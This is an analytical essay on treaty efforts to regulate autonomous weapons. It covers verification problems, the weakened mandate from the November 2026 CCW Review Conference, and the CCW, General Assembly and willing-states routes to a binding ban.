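When states are truly tempted to cheat, a treaty has to reduce the reward for cheating. Suppose that B watches A and builds the weapons too if it discovers a violation early enough. A gets 3 if it keeps its word, 4 if it cheats without being caught, and 1 if B catches it. If the chance of discovery is one in two, cheating yields 2.5 on average, so A does better by keeping its word. If the chance is one in ten, cheating yields 3.7 and the treaty will probably fail. With these numbers, A does better by keeping its word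 only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Penalties such as sanctions would lower that threshold.

A treaty needs both a way to detect cheating and some reason for states to believe from the start that their rivals will comply. A state that already expects its rival to cheat will prefer to start building at once, because if it holds back while the rival builds, it can at best catch up later.

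RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) notes that Washington and Moscow limited their strategic nuclear weapons in the 1970s without trusting each other, because both thought an unlimited race was more dangerous. The article urges the United States and China to do the same for AI. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He suggested that the two countries discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define.

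In the table, both states would rather stop than race, but this may be wrong about the United States. A government that seeks a "decisive and enduring" advantage expects to win the race. If it values winning more than mutual restraint, it has no dilemma and would gain nothing from even a perfectly enforced treaty. The US position could change if China kept pace, or if armed groups began to acquire cheap copies of American drones. It would also change if the United States lost a base in an accident, as Gallego fears.

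The table also leaves out other states. Two states that trusted each other might still build autonomous weapons because of a third, and Russia is already fighting a war in which the other side is testing similar weapons.

### Checking for something that lies in software

The nuclear agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites to count missile silos and submarines. Nobody can count autonomous weapons this way, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval before it dives may differ from one that doesn't by only a single setting.

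Governments have good reasons not to let inspectors see a weapon's software. The code would reveal how the weapon recognises its targets, and therefore how to fool it. Inspection would also prove little about which software an army would use in a war. An army could show inspectors a version that always requires human approval, keep a version without that requirement on a server, and load it onto thousands of drones when fighting began.

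Watching the drone in tests has the same weakness. An inspector may watch it wait for approval a hundred times without learning what it does when its radio link fails, which is when an army would want it to act alone.

Governments could instead deposit a digital fingerprint of each weapon's approved software, a short string of characters computed from the whole program that changes if the program is altered. Investigators who recovered a drone could then check whether it was running the approved version without the government having to publish the code. This would work well for a missile whose software changes every few years, but badly for drones whose makers update them every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, because each update produces a new fingerprint. A match would also show only that the software was the declared version, and someone would still have to establish what that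 version does.

Hardware sometimes shows whether a drone attacked on its own, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia, but a drone with an antenna may still have done so. Software that recognises people is not proof either, because the drone might use it to avoid them. Investigators would have to show that the drone was set to attack the people it recognised.

The chance of discovery therefore depends on what a treaty prohibits. An army that used forbidden drones every day in a long war would very likely be caught, because it would leave a lot of wreckage, some of it still containing readable software. A country that only stored the forbidden software could probably avoid detection for years. A ban on use is much easier to check than a ban on development or possession, although the latter would do more to stop an arms race before a war.

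Because switching is easy, restraint is also less dangerous than it appears in the table. A state that gave up nuclear missiles would need years to rebuild them, but one that kept ordinary drones and a tested recognition program could respond to a violation within days. Governments that fear being unprepared for a violation might therefore accept a treaty, but their rivals would know that they could break it just as quickly.

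## What the November 2026 Review Conference decided

The seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. It left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules* that negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Earlier in the week, a clear majority of governments had been willing to go much further.

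### What governments proposed

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to the CCW's annual meeting that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The existing group had met for 30 days in three years, so the seven states were asking for two and a half times as many meeting days a year.

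Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Negotiators would meet for 15 days in each of the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028. Schialer drafted the proposal as incoming chair of one of the conference's main committees, so it was not Peru's national position. It allowed five more days of negotiation than the seven states wanted, but took a year longer. Both proposals were for a binding protocol.

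The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The talks would have lasted until roughly the next Review Conference and would not have produced a treaty.

Several European governments were in between. On 22 October, France, Germany and Italy had joined a coalition of 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate, while Britain stayed out. At the conference, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc. These positions look like a retreat, although a mandate can set a strict timetable and still leave the legal form open.

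A hybrid of binding and voluntary rules can still be strong. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war contains binding duties to clear unexploded munitions and a voluntary technical annex on good practice. A protocol on autonomous weapons could combine binding prohibitions with voluntary advice on testing. The risk is that governments agree to a hybrid before deciding which parts will be binding, then put everything that matters into the voluntary part. Germany's wording conceded more, because governments can call almost any text they agree on an instrument.

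### Russia's objection to the agenda

Governments needed an agenda before they could formally discuss any of this, and Russia would not approve one. It objected to how observers take part. Observers are organisations that attend and speak at CCW meetings without being parties. The European Union has been an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine, as Løvold explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

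Russia wanted all observers to speak in one slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would have to end. Ireland's delegate said this amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that it would let a single delegation override the conference president. The United States also objected to the conditions, although its position on the treaty was close to Russia's.

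Russia had made the same demand a few days earlier at two smaller CCW meetings, one about explosive remnants of war and the other about mines and booby traps. Both ended without an agenda. Neither concerned autonomous weapons, which suggests that Russia's grievance against the EU was genuine and not simply a way to delay a treaty, although it did cause delay. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda at the Review Conference's opening session, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

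The CCW's parties cannot settle a procedural dispute by majority vote, as many international bodies can, so one government that rejects the agenda can stop formal work on every subject. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement", which gives any government that withholds its agreement far more influence than a single member should have.

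Governments got around the veto by holding the talks informally and without observers, which let them discuss a mandate, but they still needed Russia's agreement to adopt one. The EU lost fairly little by being shut out, since all 27 of its members are parties to the convention and can speak for themselves. The ICRC and the campaign groups have no member states to speak for them. If the exclusion applied to every observer, the ICRC was absent while states were rewriting the mandate that its president, Spoljaric, had asked for.

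The closed talks also left little public record. The most detailed account comes from Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. His description of the successive drafts is specific and fits what the news agencies reported, but some of what he writes about motives is hearsay, as he acknowledges.

### The count of 98 states

Jurist reports that by the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The CCW's parties did not vote on the question, so the figure comes from the campaigners' own monitoring of governments' positions. Reuters, in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), put the number of countries supporting binding rules at around 100, and the Guardian put it at more than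 100.

If all 98 governments are parties to the convention, they make up about 77% of its 128 members. But a government can be "open to" a protocol while preferring something weaker, and the 98 may well include France and Germany.

In August, Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. That count was narrower than the figure of 98, because a government might want a treaty but dislike that draft. Some of the difference is probably new support gained during the autumn, but the two counts cannot show how much.

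States agreed less on the timetable than on the principle. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, while only about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. If the parties had been able to vote, they would probably have adopted something close to Schialer's plan.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that seven governments resisted binding rules: the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Israel and Russia. Even if the diplomats missed several, outright opponents were a small minority of the convention's members.

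### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The draft mandate lost most of its force between Thursday evening and early Saturday morning. The stages below follow Løvold's account.

| When | What the draft provided for |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a binding protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
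| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then a similar instrument without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
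| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

On Thursday, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. Delegates were also arguing about what a protocol would do. In one heavily qualified sentence, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

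That sentence would have affected the ICRC's two proposed bans differently. Banning weapons whose effects nobody can predict would arguably clarify existing law, since attacks with uncontrollable effects are already illegal, but banning weapons that target people would be new law, at least where there are no civilians. Any government could have replied that the second ban was not "necessary", and under the consensus rule that objection would have kept it out.

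The idea of a "framework protocol", raised on Friday afternoon, seems to have puzzled everybody, because the CCW is already a framework convention and nobody could explain where a second framework would fit. Governments soon dropped the idea.

By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had given up the commitment to a binding text, the main thing Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for, but Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although it has belonged for decades to the CCW, whose full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

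The objection to "negotiate" is also hard to explain on legal grounds, since governments often negotiate non-binding declarations. Delegates told one another that Moscow had not authorized the head of the Russian delegation to accept negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, or it may have been a bargaining tactic, since a diplomat who says he lacks authority is hard to persuade. The other governments could not find out which it was before morning.

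They gave in partly because the expert group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, and the group would have ended without a new decision. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The parties had agreed the previous mandate at an annual meeting in 2023, so they could have tried again at the next one, but Russia would have had the same veto there. The same fear had already helped to weaken the experts' report in September.

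It is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to the United States. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible, and Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including these two, prevented a treaty mandate. The last objections that anyone has described were Russia's, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia. But while Russia was refusing even to negotiate, other governments that disliked binding rules did not have to block anything themselves. If Russia had accepted the two o'clock text, it would have become clear whether the United States could accept it too.

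### What the mandate requires

The operative phrase is "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". By comparison, the 2023 mandate, which UNODA (2025) reprints, was for the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument".

The group spent three years assembling elements of an instrument, and it now has to write the instrument itself. This is a real step forward, and it follows from the September report, which recommended that the conference decide how the group might continue. The agreed elements are the obvious place to start. Governments can again propose the provisions cut in September, but each provision will need the consent of the governments that had it removed.

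"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" mainly because it replaced that word. In UN usage, the verb does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the committee's text. The group in Geneva, however, has to write an "instrument", and according to Politico the decision does not mention a legally binding one. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" therefore set back supporters of a treaty more than replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate", although the second change came last and attracted more attention.

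The group must also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The 2023 mandate only required it not to prejudge the matter. The recommendation is due by 2028, when the group reports back.

Because decisions require consensus, however, the parties may not reach one. A government that opposes a treaty has three opportunities to stop it. It can reject strong provisions while the group is drafting, prevent the group from recommending a protocol, or block adoption when the parties consider the group's work. Russia would not have to join a protocol even if the parties adopted one, so its veto lets it stop other countries from making a commitment within the CCW that would not bind Russia.

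Leaving the legal form until last may also make the drafting harder. The argument over "shall" and "should", which kept a paragraph out of the September report, could now come up over every rule. A government might, for example, promise realistic tests in a voluntary text but refuse the same sentence if a court could one day hold it to that promise. On the other hand, leaving the form open lets governments work on the substance first, and by 2028 some may find that they could accept most of the text as law. The last three years give little reason to expect this of Russia or the United States.

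Stanciuc, following Politico, places the instrument under international humanitarian law. If the group keeps to that, the instrument will not cover police forces, which the ICRC had warned might also use autonomous weapons against people.

### How the conference's hosts and critics judged it

The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland had reason to be pleased, since its ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference and had started the week without an agenda. Jurist reports that he and the ministry defended the result as a compromise, because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The ministry described the task as drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating"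 the use of these weapons, which overstates the mandate, because governments had just taken prohibitions and restrictions out of the text.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, also spoke of a "significant achievement". But she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, and recalled that Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The 2023 appeal set that year as the deadline for finishing negotiations, not for launching them as ABC News reports, so the conference fell further short of his original aim than the article suggests.

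The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. According to Jurist, it asked for rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a stronger phrase than the "control and human judgment" that governments had accepted in September.

Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already using such technology on the battlefield, including AI for choosing targets, and that delay put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, accused governments of putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said they had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

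Tegmark's complaint is a little unfair to the mandate, since drafting an instrument is more than talking about one. But van Rooijen is right about the harm of waiting. Two years is roughly the time between the test reported near Bakhmut in 2024 and the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and in that time AI guidance went from a rarity to something Russia was reportedly fitting to its cheapest drones. "Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which had pushed for a one-year deadline.

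A diplomat from another country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". This is probably the fairest of the judgements. The final mandate at least does not rule out a protocol. On Friday evening Reuters was still reporting, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The conference could also have ended with no group, or with five years of talks about guidelines.

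### What the appeal gained

Guterres and Spoljaric got only one part of what they had asked for, a process for writing an instrument. They did not get the word "negotiate", a commitment to binding law, or any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The phrase the parties agreed on also does not mention weapons that target people, the subject of the red line in the August appeal.

It is difficult to say how much the appeal contributed to the support. The call by 50 states, the proposal by the seven and Schialer's draft all came within about two months of it. But more than 70 states had already said by August that they were ready to negotiate, and governments knew that the old mandate was expiring, so many would probably have made proposals anyway. The appeal may have encouraged undecided governments, but it evidently did not change the minds of the few that could block a decision under the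 consensus rule.

The choice of forum now looks worse than it did in August, when Guterres and Spoljaric called the conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations. Pakistan's delegate told the conference on Tuesday that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This leaves out the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants, which mostly concerns what happens after the fighting, but even counting that protocol, the last success was more than two decades ago.

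The result may even make it harder to move negotiations out of the CCW. A government that would rather not choose between the CCW and a treaty written elsewhere can now say it wants to see what the experts produce in 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so he will not be there to press it.

Spoljaric returned to the subject on 24 November, three days after the conference ended, in a speech to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States both have a permanent veto. The speech was part of a high-level debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. The ICRC (2026) published it under a title to the effect that people must keep control over how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology armies use. This is broader than the August appeal, since "technology" could include the targeting software that the appeal left out.

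## How a binding treaty could still be made

The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument that may never become law. Governments that want a treaty can try to turn the group's text into a CCW protocol, ask the UN General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, or write a treaty among themselves. These routes differ mainly in how many governments it takes to block a treaty. Any treaty would bind only the states that chose to join it.

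### A new protocol to the CCW

Any party to the CCW may propose a new protocol. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), the Secretary-General then asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on the proposal, and must convene one if a majority agrees, which means at least 65 of the 128 parties. By September, Automated Decision Research had counted 70 parties ready to negotiate based on the experts' text, so there may already be enough support to call a conference without Russia's consent. States that never joined the CCW could also take part.

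Russia could still block a protocol, because the conference must adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, according to a history on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The convention does not contain the word "consensus", so a majority could argue that "the same manner" means only at a conference of states. But the parties have worked by consensus for decades, and many would probably refuse to join a protocol adopted over an objection. Russia could also block the conference's agenda, as it did in November.

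Once the parties have adopted a protocol, each government decides whether to accept it. The protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state notifies the UN of its consent. For a state that accepts it later, it takes effect six months after that state's notification. Some states take years to accept a protocol. United Nations treaty records show that the United States joined the convention in 1995 but accepted its protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009.

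Three earlier texts under the same rule give an idea of how long a protocol would take.

| Text | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | 2 years 9 months |
| Amendment extending the convention to civil wars | 21 December 2001 | 18 May 2004 | 2 years 5 months |
| Protocol on explosive remnants of war | 28 November 2003 | 12 November 2006 | Just under 3 years |

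The fixed delay made up only six months of each period. The rest was the time 20 governments took to complete their own procedures, which often include a vote in parliament.

If the parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at their annual meeting in November 2028, it would enter into force between April and November 2031 at the pace of earlier protocols. An annual meeting adopted the 2003 protocol, so another could adopt this one. If 20 governments consented at once, the protocol could take effect in May 2029, but none of the earlier protocols came close to that speed. The parties might also leave the decision to the next Review Conference, around 2031, and the rules would then probably not apply before 2034.

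The laser protocol shows that the CCW can act quickly when no major army has much to lose. States adopted it at the end of a three-week session in Vienna, during the first Review Conference. They needed two more sessions in Geneva, the last in May 1996, to agree on stricter rules for landmines, which armies valued more. Those rules restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them, so several disappointed governments began work on a separate treaty the same year.

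A CCW protocol would also be weak in a war where one side had not accepted it, because the states that had accepted it would have to follow it only in their dealings with one another. Suppose Poland accepted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and Russia did not. In a war with Russia, the protocol would not stop Poland from using such weapons against Russian soldiers unless Russia declared that it accepted the ban and then applied it. The general laws of war would still protect those soldiers.

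### A vote in the General Assembly

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions do not oblige states to give up a weapon, but they can set up a conference to write a treaty and decide the conference's dates, mandate and decision rule. An ordinary resolution needs a simple majority of those voting, and a resolution on an important question needs two-thirds. The conference can then also adopt a treaty by vote.

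States have passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. They vote in the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, and again a few weeks later in the full General Assembly. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
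| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That CCW parties finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations" |

Belarus, Mali and Niger joined India and Russia in voting against the 2023 draft in committee, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, and Iran and Türkiye were among those that abstained. Totals change from one vote to the next partly because different countries are present. The first resolution, for example, received 12 fewer votes in favour in the full Assembly than in committee, and one fewer against.

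The 2024 resolution did the most to give the UN General Assembly its own role. It set up consultations in New York, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) describes as a new forum for the subject. The consultations included countries that do not belong to the CCW, for the first time according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. But they were informal and could not produce a draft treaty.

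The 2025 UN resolution sent the work back to Geneva. It encouraged "further exchanges" but scheduled none, and it addressed its only request about a treaty to the CCW's parties. It also acknowledged that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, an argument that critics of a ban often make. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, thought that year's resolutions on military technology were noticeably more muted than those of 2024.

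In October 2026 a fourth resolution won 163 votes in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is 84% of the UN's members, and seven more votes than a year earlier. The vote came before the Review Conference, so it does not show how many governments want to start negotiations in New York now that the conference in Geneva has refused to start them.

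A General Assembly proposal to negotiate a treaty would almost certainly get fewer votes than a vaguer resolution. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, although general resolutions in favour of nuclear disarmament usually do much better. On autonomous weapons, the best guide is the count of 130 states that support a legally binding instrument, about two-thirds of the membership. That count may include the Holy See and Palestine, which cannot vote but were on the list of 40 supporters that Human Rights Watch (2021) published after the previous Review Conference. Because abstentions don't count towards the total, the supporters could probably still win a two-thirds vote if most of them were willing to move the negotiations out of Geneva.

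The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked in a forum that requires consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if Russia rejects the experts' draft. They would have a nearly finished text, but one that governments had weakened to win Russia's consent. Before the vote, they could restore the provisions cut in September 2026, but they would then have to persuade undecided states to accept a text those states had not negotiated.

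The nuclear ban and the Arms Trade Treaty also indicate how long a new treaty might take. Negotiators finished the nuclear ban in July 2017, less than seven months after the Assembly's vote, but it did not take effect until January 2021. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect about 21 months after its adoption. If the Assembly voted in December 2027 to start negotiations, and they went as quickly as those on the nuclear ban, a treaty could take effect between 2030 and early 2032.

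### A treaty among willing states

Governments can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They agreed the text in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. The treaty entered into force in March 1999.

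Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The CCW's 2006 Review Conference did not agree to negotiate a ban on them, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo in February 2007. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010.

In both cases, the host invited governments that already accepted the goal, and those governments set the rules. If they could not all agree, two-thirds of them could adopt the text. A government that opposed a ban could stay away but could not stop the others from adopting one.

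Human Rights Watch recommended this model in 2021, after the sixth Review Conference had gone much like the seventh. It said Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations at the sixth. That conference gave the experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. Steve Goose, the organisation's arms director, concluded that countries needed "a different avenue". Countries stayed in the CCW for another five years, which did produce a definition and a partial draft.

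The next table compares the three routes. The dates assume that each goes about as fast as its precedents.

| | CCW protocol | General Assembly | Willing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The CCW's 128 parties | All UN members that attend | Governments that accept the host's aim |
| Rule for adopting it | Consensus | A vote, if the mandate allows it | Usually two-thirds if agreement fails |
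| Who must follow it | States that accept it, mainly towards one another | States that join | States that join |
| In force if work starts in 2027 | 2031, if the parties adopt a protocol in 2028 | 2030 to early 2032 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| In force if governments first wait for the CCW's result in 2028 | Not applicable | 2031 to early 2033 | Mid-2031 to mid-2032 |

Waiting for the CCW would delay the other two routes by one or two years. Governments might accept that if they thought the experts' work could bring in states that would otherwise refuse to join. If they expect Russia to block a protocol anyway, they gain little by waiting except a better draft.

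The landmine model would be harder to copy for autonomous weapons. Rich armies could do without anti-personnel mines fairly easily by the 1990s, but Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, written in late 2025, argues that autonomy now runs through sensors, drones and command networks, and that few states will give up what they see as the future of warfare. The campaign against mines could also introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs to them, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed any victim of a drone that was searching for people on its own.

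### A strong treaty without the main producers, or a weak one with them

The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join a treaty made through either of the two routes that avoid the veto. A CCW protocol could include all three, but only if it required little of them. Which approach is better depends largely on how much a treaty influences states that don't join it.

Suppose that, without any treaty, the states that would refuse to join a complete ban would carry out 90% of autonomous attacks on people. A ban that all other states obeyed would prevent the remaining 10%. A weak treaty that everyone joined would do better only if it prevented more than 10% of all attacks. If the ban also shamed the outsiders into cutting their attacks by a tenth, it would prevent 19% in total, and the weak treaty would have to prevent more than that. These numbers are invented, but the comparison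 explains why campaigners care so much about stigma.

States faced almost the same choice over cluster munitions in 2011. The United States and other major producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones. About 50 governments, many of them members of a stricter treaty, rejected it because they thought it would make the newer weapons seem acceptable, and the protocol failed. This left the United States free to keep old stocks that the protocol would have forbidden it to use. Whether the governments were right to reject it depends on how much the stricter treaty had changed American behaviour.

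The evidence is mixed on whether a weapons treaty restrains countries that haven't joined it. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American company that made them, said in 2016 that it would stop, citing falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals difficult. In 2023, however, the United States began sending cluster munitions from its stockpile to Ukraine, where Russia had been using them since the start of the full-scale invasion. Russia and Ukraine don't belong to the treaty either.

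The record on landmines is somewhat better. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen did. The United States stayed outside the treaty but hardly used these mines after the 1991 Gulf War. It had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot be the only reason for its restraint. American forces also fought mostly abroad and on the offensive in those years, where mines would have been of limited use. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Russia, which also never joined, has laid them across large parts of Ukraine.

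Both treaties seem to have made the weapons rarer and harder to sell in ordinary times, but to have had the least effect on non-member countries during a large war. This is a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, since armies are developing them fastest in such a war. A treaty might still limit exports considerably, because a company that makes drones for many countries would lose customers if 100 governments could not buy one of its products.

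A strong treaty can gain members later. China did not vote for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined it in 2020. A weak treaty can be strengthened, as the CCW's mine rules were in 1996, but under the consensus rule every improvement needs the consent of the states that wanted it weak. A ban without the main producers would be better than a protocol that only restates existing law, because the protocol would prevent almost nothing. A protocol that included Russia and the United States and set real limits on how long and over what area the weapons could operate would be better than either, but neither government has shown any sign of accepting one.

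### The states that left the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and their governments said they needed every available means to deter an invasion. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that is at war when the treaty's six-month notice period ends remains a member until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

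About 160 states remain in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so it has not collapsed. But the states that left were among those most likely to need the mines, and the real test of a ban is whether members keep to it when they have a reason to break it. Members promised never to use mines, whoever they were fighting. That promise became harder to keep for Finland than for New Zealand, because Finland has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which uses mines freely.

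Under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the same governments would face the same neighbour, and they would have less to rebuild if they left. Finland destroyed its stock of anti-personnel mines and has to make or buy new ones, but a country with ordinary drones might need only new software to make them banned weapons. Outsiders would struggle to detect that software before anyone used it.

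The CCW's reciprocity rule is one solution. If the landmine treaty had applied only between its members, Finland could have stayed in and still planned to mine its border against Russia. A similar clause might persuade exposed states to join a ban on autonomous weapons. But the ban would then not apply in the wars where it mattered most. The clause also fits badly with the argument from dignity, since a soldier does not lose his dignity because his government refused to sign a treaty. A longer notice period for withdrawal would be a better compromise. The CCW already requires a year, twice as long as the landmine treaty, and neither treaty lets a state that is at war leave until the fighting ends.

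### Who favours which route

Most governments favour the CCW for now, but for opposite reasons. At the experts' last session, Brazil spoke for 47 countries that wanted to negotiate "within the CCW" because it had the draft and included the major military powers. India and Russia also prefer the CCW, where each has a veto.

Campaigners care less about the forum, and Human Rights Watch has favoured an independent process since 2021. Project Ploughshares thinks the CCW has probably "exhausted its usefulness" as a negotiating forum, although it credits the talks with building support for the two-tier approach. It suggests Canada and other middle powers, which have less invested in these weapons, could help turn broad principles into commitments.

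Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks the governments most committed to binding rules are "increasingly prepared" to leave the CCW if it stays blocked (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). This is his personal opinion, and he named no government with a plan to do so. He expects a decision on something like the Oslo process to depend on what the experts produce by 2028 and whether the majority is then willing to act.

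Waiting is the most likely course, because the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to do so. Supporters of a treaty could still act in the meantime. At the First Committee's session in autumn 2027, they could pass a resolution that schedules negotiations in New York for 2029 unless the CCW has adopted a protocol by then. A government that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva would then have a reason to compromise, which it lacks as long as a veto ends the matter.

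### What changes when Guterres leaves

Guterres's second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. Supporters of a treaty will lose an advocate who has pressed governments on the subject since 2018, but the results of his past appeals suggest that they may not lose much influence. He asked the 2021 Review Conference for "an ambitious plan", but neither that conference nor the 2026 one opened treaty negotiations.

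Guterres's successor may well be more cautious. The General Assembly appoints a Secretary-General only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto a candidate. A Secretary-General who wants a second term will need their consent again five years later. Guterres was already in his last term when he made his appeals in 2023 and 2026.

Other officials can keep arguing for a treaty. Deen reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for one in November. The ICRC's position also does not depend on who runs the UN.

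The next Secretary-General will have the same formal duties as Guterres. Whatever his or her views on autonomous weapons, the Secretary-General must convene a conference on a new protocol if 65 parties to the CCW ask for one. He or she must also have the UN's staff organise negotiations if the General Assembly votes for them and asks the staff to do so.
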